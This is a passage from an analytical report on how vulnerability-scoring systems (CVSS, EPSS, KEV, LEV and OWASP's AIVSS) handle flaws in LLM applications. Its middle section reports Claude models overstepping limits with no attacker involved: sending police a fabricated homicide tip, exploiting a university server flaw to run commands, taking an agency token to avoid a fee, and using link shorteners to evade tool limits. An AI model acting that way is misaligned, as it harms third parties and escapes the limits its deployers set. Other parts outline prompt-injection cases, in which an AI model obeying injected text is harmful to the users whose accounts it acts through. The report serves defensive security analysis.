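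Published flaws in which the main harm is an action other than running code seem to be rare. Of the seven flaws discussed so far, five end with the attacker's code or commands running, and the records of the other two emphasise leaked information. None of the seven has a sent message, a purchase or a deleted folder as its main harm. Seven flaws are too few to give a rate, and they are not a random sample, but there are reasons to expect the pattern.

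One reason is that a flaw that causes some other harm is scored as code execution if it also allows that. If an agent can run shell commands, an attacker who makes it delete a folder could also make it do almost anything else, and the analyst must score the reasonable worst case. Security researchers also have more to gain from demonstrating code execution, which suppliers already recognise as serious. And many of the assistants that send mail or buy things are hosted services, whose flaws are less likely to reach a public record.

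### Flaws that never get a record

Whether a failure qualifies for a CVE can depend on how somebody describes it. VulnCheck classified the PraisonAI flaw as an insecure default, which the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability. If the filter had instead blocked everything it recognised, and an attacker had found wording it missed, the supplier could have cited the rule that getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count. The agent's owner would have suffered the same unauthorised payment in both cases.

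The repair has the same limitation. It lowered the threshold by changing one line of code, and the record now lists version 4.6.78 as fixed. That version should stop text that triggers a single check, but it won't stop an injection that triggers none. A customer who reads "fixed" may not realise this.

The supplier of a hosted assistant can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and if the researcher who found it also keeps quiet, nobody else will know there was anything to record. Without a record, customers have no prompt to check whether they were affected. If the flaw only leaked data, they would want to know what had leaked. If it sent messages, they would also need to search the Sent folder, warn the recipients and perhaps reverse payments.

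Suppliers may also argue that the assistant behaved as intended, and that the company running it is responsible for what it sends because the employee connected the mailbox, granted permission to send and could have kept approval prompts on. This argument is fair if the supplier explicitly warned customers never to turn the prompts off, but much weaker if the assistant sends mail without confirmation by default. Permission to send mail in general is also different from permission to send this particular message.

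A supplier can avoid the argument by not replying, as happened with the CERT Coordination Center's note on voice agents. An outside CNA can still assign an identifier, but it has to judge the product without the supplier's help.

### Records of flaws that never existed

CNAs can also accept reports of flaws that do not exist. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published a batch of 55 advisories, many of them about the database engine SQLite. Some entered the official CVE list before anyone checked them. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a study for the security company JFrog, concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabrications, apparently written by AI. The remaining one described a real bug but added unverified details.

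Berger tested six of the SQLite reports by compiling the versions they named and running the attack code they supplied. None of it caused a crash. Some reports blamed functions that did not exist in the version concerned, and one cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. The six nevertheless had scores from 7.5 to 9.8. Red Hat, which distributes SQLite with its own software, initially gave one of these nonexistent bugs 10.0 and reduced it a day later to 7.6, still a high rating.

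The episode led to a dispute about the burden of proof. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE seemed to accept reports from anybody without validation, yet demanded validation before it would take one down. On the other side, The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* quotes Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, as saying that a CNA often cannot verify a report itself. MITRE handles reports about thousands of products that it did not write. If it had to reproduce every flaw, genuine records would take much longer to appear, and if it withdrew records whenever a supplier objected, suppliers could get records of real flaws removed.

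Both points are sound, but the correction came quickly. Two days after Hipp's complaint, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about the rejections in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. It helped that the claims were easy to disprove, since anyone can check whether a file has a line 3555.

A false report of prompt injection would be harder to refute. If an injection works on 5% of attempts, a CNA that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.95²⁰). A failed test therefore does not show that the reporter made the flaw up. The supplier may also have changed the model since the report. Reporters should supply logs of the tool calls, the exact model version and the number of attempts, including failures.

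### Why the CNA's score now usually stands alone

Until April 2026, NIST's analysts gave a second opinion on most scores. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, under a policy that took effect on 15 April, NIST fully analyses only exploited flaws and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. NIST labels all other flaws in the NVD "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

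Visual Studio is common enough that a new flaw like Copilot's would probably qualify through federal use. Flowise and PraisonAI are less certain.

In a full analysis, NIST adds a score and standardised lists of affected products, which help security teams match a record to the software they run. Records without this analysis are harder to use automatically, and contradictions like the one between 3.1.2 and 3.1.3 in the Flowise record are more likely to go uncorrected.

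Even a priority flaw now normally has only the score its CNA gave it. When NVD published the August flaw in Flowise, its page, *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), showed GitHub's score of 9.5 and no NIST assessment. Users have to ask for a second score, which they would do only if they already suspected a problem.

NIST also no longer rechecks every record that changes after analysis, only those where it knows the change materially affects its earlier work. This matters for LLM applications because a supplier might revise a score after replacing the model, and NIST would not automatically review the revision.

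NIST analysed 45% more CVEs in 2025 than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST therefore moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always analysed those first.

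Losing the second score matters more for LLM applications than for most software, because analysts have fewer settled precedents. The April flaw in Flowise could score 8.1 or 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, depending on whether the analyst considers it difficult to persuade a model. A second analyst might also have asked why the PraisonAI vector listed no integrity impact for unauthorised tool calls.

However, a second score never proved that a flaw existed. According to Berger, NVD quickly marked several of the invented SQLite flaws as critical, and CISA's team agreed. An analyst who works only from the written description can check whether the vector matches it, but cannot tell whether the description is true. CNAs may also know the product better than a government analyst who has a few minutes for each record. A team that depends on an AI assistant can compare the vector with the description and ask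 the CNA about any mismatch.

### Actions with no attacker

All the real flaws above need an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes harmful or unwanted actions that its Claude models took on real websites with no attacker involved. Anthropic sorted them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

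In the best-known case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a made-up tip about seeing someone in the area. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic did not discover the tip, sent on 18 July 2026, until 28 September.

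In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, working on a statistics project, obtained an access token from a state agency's website and used it to query a database without paying the usual fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) identifies the data as Georgia's aggregate vote counts. Anthropic said the model had not touched the voter registration system or any individual's records.

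Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic is less sure about the police tip, where the model seems only to have been producing an example. None of these cases is a confused deputy problem, because no outsider was using the model's authority.

CVSS can score the real vulnerability in the university's script, but not Claude's tendency to use such flaws, which matters more to a company deciding whether to deploy the model. If the commands gave full control of the server, and anybody could run them remotely without logging in, the script would score 9.8 in version 3.1. The score would be the same if a human intruder had found the flaw, because it describes only the university's software.

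An analyst could similarly score the vote-count website for handing out tokens too freely. Anybody could buy the data, so the confidentiality impact would be Low at most, and a Low rating gives a score of 5.3. The state's actual loss was the fee, but a base score excludes financial losses.

The police form had no flaw of this kind, because it accepted an anonymous tip as its designers intended. An analyst could still give it a score, again 5.3, by rating the false tip as a Low integrity impact and treating the model as a remote attacker facing no obstacles. The same vector would describe any person who typed a false tip into the form, so using it would mean treating the acceptance of anonymous tips as a vulnerability.

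Treating Claude as the vulnerable system does not help much either, because Attack Vector, Attack Complexity and Privileges Required all describe an attacker's position, and this case has no attacker. Those metrics contribute most of the 5.3. Without exploitability, the Low integrity impact alone would give 1.5, but CVSS 3.1 cannot produce that score because even the most difficult attack it can express has an exploitability of about 0.12.

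The people affected also disagreed about severity. Anthropic said that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", which fits a tip that went to a spam folder. The Philadelphia police found no breach of their systems but objected to fabricated information that appeared to come from someone who knew about a killing, and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". CVSS would also rate the severity as low, since one false tip does little damage to a database, but the police were concerned about what might have happened if a detective had believed it.

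A more useful measure for these cases would be how often the model does such things in ordinary work. If an agent submits an unwanted form once in every 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 20,000 tasks a day should expect one about every five days, even without an attacker. Anthropic has not published the figures needed for this calculation. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

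The repair also has no version number. Anthropic built monitoring tools that blocked every described case in testing, and it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tools work reliably. Customers who run the same model without those tools don't get that protection.

Some of this behaviour could still become a vulnerability as the CVE Program defines it. An outsider who learned that an agent tends to work around obstacles could build a web page with an obstacle that leads the agent to do something harmful. The tendency would then be an exploitable weakness, and an analyst could fill in the whole vector. A supplier that discovers an unintended action should therefore test whether text from an outsider can trigger it, and request a CVE if it can.

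## The probability that a flaw will be exploited

Microsoft's score of 7.8 for the Copilot flaw measures the damage an attacker could do, but not the likelihood that one will try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that likelihood every day for every published CVE. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes the EPSS scores. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), reports that 111 security products included them by January 2025.

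### What EPSS predicts

An EPSS score is the probability that FIRST's data partners will observe "exploitation activity" for a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines this as evidence that somebody attempted to exploit the flaw, even if the attempt failed. Trying an old exploit on thousands of patched servers therefore counts, but a successful attack that nobody detects does not.

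The prediction covers all the partners' sensors together, so a 10% score for a flaw in a mail assistant is not the chance that somebody will attack one particular customer.

The partners are a few companies that monitor their customers' networks. Some of their data comes from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. They also use intrusion detection systems, which check network traffic for signs of attack, and detection software on individual computers. FIRST needs the date of each detection because exploitation often comes in short bursts, and an undated report that attackers have used a flaw does not show whether they are still using it.

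### How the model learns

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues built version 3 from 6.4 million observed exploit attempts and describe its design in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of scoring systems, lists inputs including the supplier's name, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics, keywords in its description, online mentions and published exploit code. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, counts about 1,400 inputs, while Mell and Spring put the number at several thousand.

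Version 3 uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws with a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely. The training program builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Training also sets the model's weights, whereas FIRST's working group set the weights for CVSS 3.1 by hand.

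FIRST produces the scores in five steps:

1. It collects information about each CVE, with the date on which each item became available.
2. It collects the partners' dated detections.
3. It trains the model to find relationships between the two, using 12 months of data.
4. It tests the model on later data. To do this, it ends the training period two months in the past and checks the predictions against what happened in those two months.
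5. Every day, it updates the information about each CVE and calculates a new probability.

FIRST excludes the partners' past detections from the model's inputs. When it tried including them, the model relied on them so heavily that it gave a very low score to any flaw without recorded exploitation. A listing in CISA's KEV catalogue is an input, but FIRST treats it as a dated event, like the publication of exploit code, and the model learns what usually happens afterwards. A listing may prompt defenders to patch the flaw quickly, making it less useful to attackers, or it may attract more attackers.

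FIRST does not publish the underlying data or the model, so an outsider can see that a flaw scores 12% but cannot trace which inputs produced it.

### How well it works

EPSS version 5 took effect on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test, on data from 4 May 2026, of how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the result, though both versions were tested on the same data.

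FIRST has published a more intuitive comparison for October 2023, when EPSS version 3 was in use. It covers 139,473 CVEs with a CVSS version 3 score, of which 3,852 had exploitation activity that month. Coverage is the share of those 3,852 that a rule would have selected for patching, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that had exploitation activity.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Selected flaws with activity | Coverage | Efficiency |
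| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule requires 95% less patching, but it misses 1,417 flaws with exploitation activity, compared with 686 for the CVSS rule. Most organisations can fix only 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, so few could follow the CVSS rule. FIRST chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily for this example and does not recommend any threshold, because organisations differ in staff, budget and risk tolerance.

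### Reading a score

Low monthly probabilities add up. If a flaw has a steady score of 0.5%, and each 30-day period is independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection over twelve periods is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹² ≈ 5.8%

A flaw that a company leaves unpatched for a year therefore has roughly a 6% chance of attracting attackers somewhere in that time. Among 1,000 flaws with this score, about five should have exploitation activity in any 30-day period, although the score does not show which five.

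FIRST also publishes a percentile, which is the share of CVEs with a lower score. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a probability of 90.5% at the 95th percentile. Most CVEs have very low scores, so a flaw with a much smaller probability can have almost the same percentile. On 16 November 2026, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot had a probability of 7.17% and was at the 94th percentile. A manager who saw only "94" might think an attack was almost certain, even though the estimated chance that the partners would detect no exploitation in the next month was 93%.

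A score can also jump because FIRST has changed the model. CVELogic, a vulnerability-tracking site, shows CVE-2025-32813 rising from 11.18% to 42.35% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 took effect. This flaw is unrelated to language models, but the same could happen to any CVE. A security team that uses alerts for sharp rises should check for a new version before concluding that attackers have become more active.

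### The catalogue of known exploitation

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, whereas EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. According to SecurityWeek, a flaw can enter the catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch or workaround. The evidence is not always public, but CISA told SecurityWeek that attackers had exploited every flaw in the catalogue. Mell and Spring add that the flaw must be relevant to US government systems or critical infrastructure.

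These conditions keep the catalogue small. In December 2024 it had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. EPSS's partners detect activity against about 12,000 CVEs every month (Jacobs, 2025, *Introducing EPSS Version 4*). The gap exists partly because EPSS counts failed attempts and is not limited to systems that matter to the US government. A flaw that is absent from KEV may therefore still have been exploited, perhaps because nobody has given CISA the evidence.

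CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued in June, makes a listing in the KEV catalogue one of four factors that determine how quickly US federal agencies must patch a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that the deadline is three days for the most dangerous combinations of these factors.

A flaw can be listed in KEV and still have a low EPSS score. CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in the operating system of Juniper's network devices, is in KEV but had a reported EPSS score of only 1.7%. A team that patched only flaws scoring above 10% would have left it unpatched, even though attackers had already exploited it.

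One such case does not prove the estimate wrong, because if EPSS is accurate, about 17 in every 1,000 flaws scored at 1.7% will have exploitation activity within a month. The more important problem is that EPSS does not raise a flaw's score to 100% when exploitation is proven. FIRST describes EPSS as "pre-threat intelligence" and says that evidence of exploitation should override it.

The score may also have been low because an attacker needs access to the Juniper device before using this flaw. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, a guide for security teams, says that EPSS works best for flaws that attackers can exploit remotely. That limitation could also affect scores for flaws in coding assistants, because suppliers often rate injected instructions in a downloaded file as a local attack.

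### Estimating past exploitation

Mell and Spring proposed a way to fill the gap between the two systems. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed its exploitation. It divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and combines them:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁) × (1 − p₂w₂) × … × (1 − pₙwₙ)

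Here p is the EPSS score on the first day of a window, and w is the window's length in days divided by 30. Every w is 1 except possibly the last, because the final window may be incomplete. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that nobody observed exploitation in any window, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that somebody did. The earlier calculation for a steady 0.5% is a simple case of this formula.

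Mell and Spring apply LEV to CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a customer-support plugin for WordPress. Over 20 windows, the flaw's EPSS score never went above 16% and was usually around 5%. Its LEV was still 70%, because the small chances accumulated across the windows.

The formula gives a minimum because EPSS assumes that nobody has exploited the flaw before. If somebody has, attackers have a working exploit and a reason to use it again, so the true probability for later windows should be higher than the EPSS score.

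Mell and Spring suggest setting priorities by the highest of three values: the EPSS score, the LEV, and 1 if the flaw is in KEV. The Juniper flaw would get 1 instead of 0.017. This figure mixes past and future exploitation, so a team should not read it as the chance of an attack next month.

The derivation is sound if the EPSS scores are accurate, but small errors in them can accumulate. If EPSS gives a flaw a 2% chance of exploitation in every window when the true figure is 1%, its LEV after 24 windows is 38% instead of 21%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown, and asked companies for exploitation data to measure it.

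LEV also cannot replace KEV. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% would include no more than 60% of the KEV catalogue. Most CVEs have a very low LEV, but there are so many that attackers will exploit a considerable number of them, and LEV cannot identify which. It is more useful for estimating totals. For the 66,125 CVEs published between March 2023 and January 2025, LEV put the expected number with observed exploitation at 1,006, or 1.5%.

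### Scores for flaws in LLM applications

EPSS gives very different estimates for three flaws that attackers can exploit with injected instructions:

| Flaw | Main harm | EPSS score | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak"), CVE-2025-32711 | Leaked information | 7.17% | 16 November 2026 (version 5) |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773 | Code execution | 12.09% | 10 June 2026 (version 4) |
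| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, CVE-2025-64660 | Code execution | 0.05% | Undated |

The EchoLeak score comes from GCVE (2025), and the Visual Studio score comes from GCVE's record for that flaw. Neither record shows a KEV listing. CISA marked exploitation as "none" for both flaws, but it made those assessments within three days of publication, so they don't show whether anyone exploited the flaws later.

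Stack.watch, another vulnerability-tracking site, once showed a score of 0.57% for the Visual Studio flaw, at the 68th percentile. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) later reported that the score had risen by 5.49 percentage points in one day, to 12.09%. The model does not use the partners' detections as an input, so newly published exploit code or more online discussion could have raised the score without any attacks. CVELogic's interpretation of the rise as growing interest from attackers therefore does not follow.

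CVELogic also lists a public exploit for this flaw, although Microsoft still rates exploit code as unproven in its temporal metrics. Changing that rating to Proof-of-Concept would raise the adjusted CVSS score from 6.8 (Medium) to 7.0 (High).

The Visual Studio Code flaw scores about 240 times lower than the Visual Studio flaw, though both let an attacker run code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Visual Studio Code attack uses prompt injection to edit the user's workspace settings. However, the official description does not mention prompt injection and describes the flaw as an access-control problem that an "authorized attacker" can exploit. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) lists no public exploit in its summary. Either difference might explain the low score, but we cannot tell without access to the model.

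EchoLeak's score is the oddest. The flaw was in a hosted service, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to do, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Eighteen months later, EPSS still gave a 7.17% chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. A fixed flaw can still have a score above zero because EPSS counts failed attempts. If the score stayed at 7.17% for twelve 30-day windows, LEV would give a 59% chance that somebody had observed exploitation, even though Field Effect found no evidence of any when the flaw became public.

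KEV contains flaws in software for building or running LLM applications. In August 2026, CISA added CVE-2026-9198, a flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building such applications. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it as a code injection flaw that lets an attacker without an account run code by combining several of the program's functions. According to Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*, CISA has also listed CVE-2026-42271, a command flaw in LiteLLM, which applications use to connect to models from different suppliers.

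Both KEV entries are conventional code flaws, in which a server mishandles an attacker's requests and no model has to follow any instructions. Five flaws are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show why a KEV listing for an AI product should not count as evidence that attackers are using prompt injection.

### What the sensors may miss

EPSS can score only flaws with a published CVE. CERT/CC points out that this makes it of little use for types of flaw that never receive an identifier, or for a supplier that is still preparing a fix. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had an identifier but no record in the official CVE list. EPSS would also give no estimate for a flaw that the supplier of a hosted assistant fixed quietly, even if the assistant had already sent many fraudulent messages.

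A score can also come after attackers have begun exploiting a flaw. Attackers had already exploited 23% of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its own catalogue of known exploitation in the first half of 2026 on or before the day the CVE was published.

These limits are well documented. EPSS's sensors probably also miss injected instructions, though this is less certain. FIRST says that detection systems "only report what they are programmed to look for", and few of them probably look for injected instructions. The stranger's email to the mail assistant is ordinary prose, which an attacker can easily reword. The fraudulent message then leaves from the employee's real account with a valid token. A typical honeypot imitates a vulnerable server, so an attacker who emails office workers would probably never touch it.

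Even a mail filter that recognised the injected text might not help EPSS, because the same email could work against several suppliers' assistants and might contain nothing to show which CVE it exploits. An attack on the Langflow flaw is easier to match to a CVE because it uses functions specific to that program.

Undetected attacks would also affect the model's training. Suppose attackers exploit 40 out of 1,000 injection flaws in a month, but the partners detect exploitation of only four. The other 996 would appear in the training data as unexploited, and a model that fit this data accurately would assign an average probability of 0.4% instead of 4%. FIRST's tests would not reveal the error because they compare predictions with the same partners' detections. The error would carry over to LEV. A customer's CVSS score, or the threat multiplier in OWASP's AIVSS, would also be too low if the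 customer took the lack of detections to mean that no attacks had happened.

New types of product are also difficult to score, because the model learns from 12 months of data and exploitation of AI products is still uncommon in the public record. The model probably estimates the danger of a new assistant from more general features, such as the supplier's name and words like "command injection" in the description. Microsoft used those words for the Visual Studio flaw, so the model may score it much like a conventional command injection flaw. This is an inference from the published list of inputs, since nobody outside the project can inspect the model.

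### Perhaps attackers are not trying

There may also be few detections because there are few attacks. Researchers disclosed EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it, which may have left attackers no opportunity to exploit it. Criminals also have simpler methods. Somebody who wants a company's customers to pay into the wrong account can send a conventional phishing email, without finding out which assistant the company uses or whether its model will follow the attacker's instructions. The low attack success rates measured for the most resistant models give attackers another reason to use other methods.

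Attackers seem to prefer flaws that require no user interaction. Rapid7, a security company, found that 62% of the flaws with known exploitation in the second quarter of 2026 required none, up from 53% a year earlier. Many injected instructions do require it, because they work only when somebody asks the assistant to read something. But Rapid7's figure covers only detected exploitation, so it would exclude injected emails that nobody noticed.

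The two explanations could both be true, and the available data are not enough to determine how much each contributes. Suppliers of hosted assistants are best placed to find out, because they can search their logs for known injected texts and check which tools the assistant called afterwards. Until they publish such results, a low EPSS score is reasonable evidence that attackers are ignoring a conventional flaw in an LLM application, but only weak evidence when the flaw depends on injected instructions. A company whose assistant can send mail or make payments should not postpone a fix because of a low score alone.

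### AI products and AI-discovered flaws

VulnCheck recorded 28 flaws in AI products with known exploitation in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). They made up almost 6% of the 495 flaws in its catalogue for the period (CyberScoop, 2026). Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for nearly a third. The AI products included agents, tools for building models and gateways like LiteLLM. VulnCheck's categories describe the product, not the method of attack, so the 28 may include flaws that were exploited without injected instructions.

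The 6% is also not the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in an AI product. Calculating that would require the total number of published flaws in AI products. For example, 28 would be 2.8% of 1,000 flaws but 0.7% of 4,000.

Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports from the same research that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with the help of AI. This is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period. The figure covers flaws found with AI in any software, not just LLM applications. It would include a flaw that an AI tool finds in a web browser, but not an injection flaw that a person finds in a mail assistant.

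The 1.3% is relevant to a different concern, that AI tools will uncover huge numbers of flaws for criminals to use. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck had confirmed exploitation of one. Garrity concluded that, for now, advanced models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

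That conclusion may change, because attackers may still exploit some of the newer AI-discovered flaws. Half of the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 were added more than 80 days after their CVEs appeared.

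## OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Unlike EPSS and KEV, its severity score accounts for what an application can do once an attacker controls it. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount that depends on how much autonomy, access and memory the agent has.

Ken Huang, who leads the project, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026) still listed it as the current version in July. OWASP had planned to go straight from version 0.5 to 1.0, but more than 1,000 public comments led to another draft.

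### The amplification premise

OWASP calls an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP considers it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The premise is based on a real limitation of CVSS, whose scores stop rising once every impact is High. But the SQL example is not the best illustration, because an attacker who can exploit the flaw can often read the database without using the agent.

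The premise is also harder to apply to the mail assistant, which has no separate technical flaw for its abilities to amplify. Without tools, the stranger's email could at worst cause the assistant to write a false summary. An analyst who rates the integrity impact as High is doing so because the assistant can send mail, so the CVSS score already reflects the assistant's tools before AIVSS adds anything for them.

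### Ten factors

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics. The last column gives the mail assistant's scores, assuming it sends mail without approval, keeps partial logs and remembers nothing between sessions.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
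| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud accounts or industrial controls | 0.5 |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Natural language directly drives actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
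| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 0 |

The mail assistant's factor sum is 5.0, though another assessor could reasonably reach a different total. A mailbox is a narrow set of tools, which suggests a score of 0.5, but the assistant could also use a business mailbox to redirect customers' payments, which suggests a higher score.

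None of the factors describes the action itself. A false meeting time and false bank details would get the same uplift, because the same agent sends both. The factors also leave out whether the victim can undo the action, how much money it costs and how many people it affects.

OWASP also leaves unclear whether an assessor should count abilities that play no part in the attack. In version 0.5, it described the factor sum as a measure of the agent's architecture. In version 0.8, it says the uplift is specific to each vulnerability, and it scores irrelevant abilities as 0 in several examples. But the scoring rubric still bases scores on what the agent can do in general. If an agent has long-term memory that the attack never uses, one assessor could score persistence as 1 and another as 0.

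### From factors to a score

Two formulas turn the factors into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and the mitigation factor depends on the defences around the agent. The assessor rounds the score to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

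| Value | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw; 0.97 if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists (the default); 0.50 if there is no known exploit |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 for weak or no mitigation (the default); 0.83 for partial mitigation; 0.67 for strong mitigation that the owner has validated and can consistently enforce |

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to the maximum because a prompt injection is often plain text that needs no compiling, and because AI systems can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

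In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker types instructions into an internet-facing agent that has access to a company's internal coding tools. The agent then infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0.

1. Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52
2. AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.0 = 9.9

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results without triggering any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1, and the factor sum is 6.5.

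1. Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
2. AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.0 = 7.1

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High, and OWASP presents it as a case where the risk comes mainly from the agent rather than the technical flaw.

However, the CVSS score of 2.1 seems to result from a mistake in the vector. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but that metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the right value is None, and the CVSS score becomes 6.3. The AIVSS score would then be 8.6, with an uplift of 2.3 instead of 5.0. An analyst could defend a CVSS score of 2.3 if another user had to ask the assistant a question before any harm occurred, but OWASP does not give that reason.

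The tool misuse vector also sets User Interaction to Active, without explaining why. If the attack needs no one but the attacker, the value should be None, which makes the CVSS score 10.0 and leaves no room for an uplift.

The self-modification score in the goal manipulation example is also doubtful. OWASP gives it a full point because the assistant updates its own goal. Under the rubric, an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5, which seems closer. With 0.5 and the original CVSS score, the result is 6.7 (Medium).

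### A weighted average with 10

The uplift is a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10. Before mitigation, the AIVSS score is therefore a weighted average of the two:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10, where k = (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

In the tool misuse example, k is 0.87, so the CVSS score has 13% of the weight. If every factor is 1 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the CVSS score has 3% of the weight and no flaw can score below 9.7. With the same multiplier and a factor sum of 7.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is High. Seven of OWASP's ten examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more.

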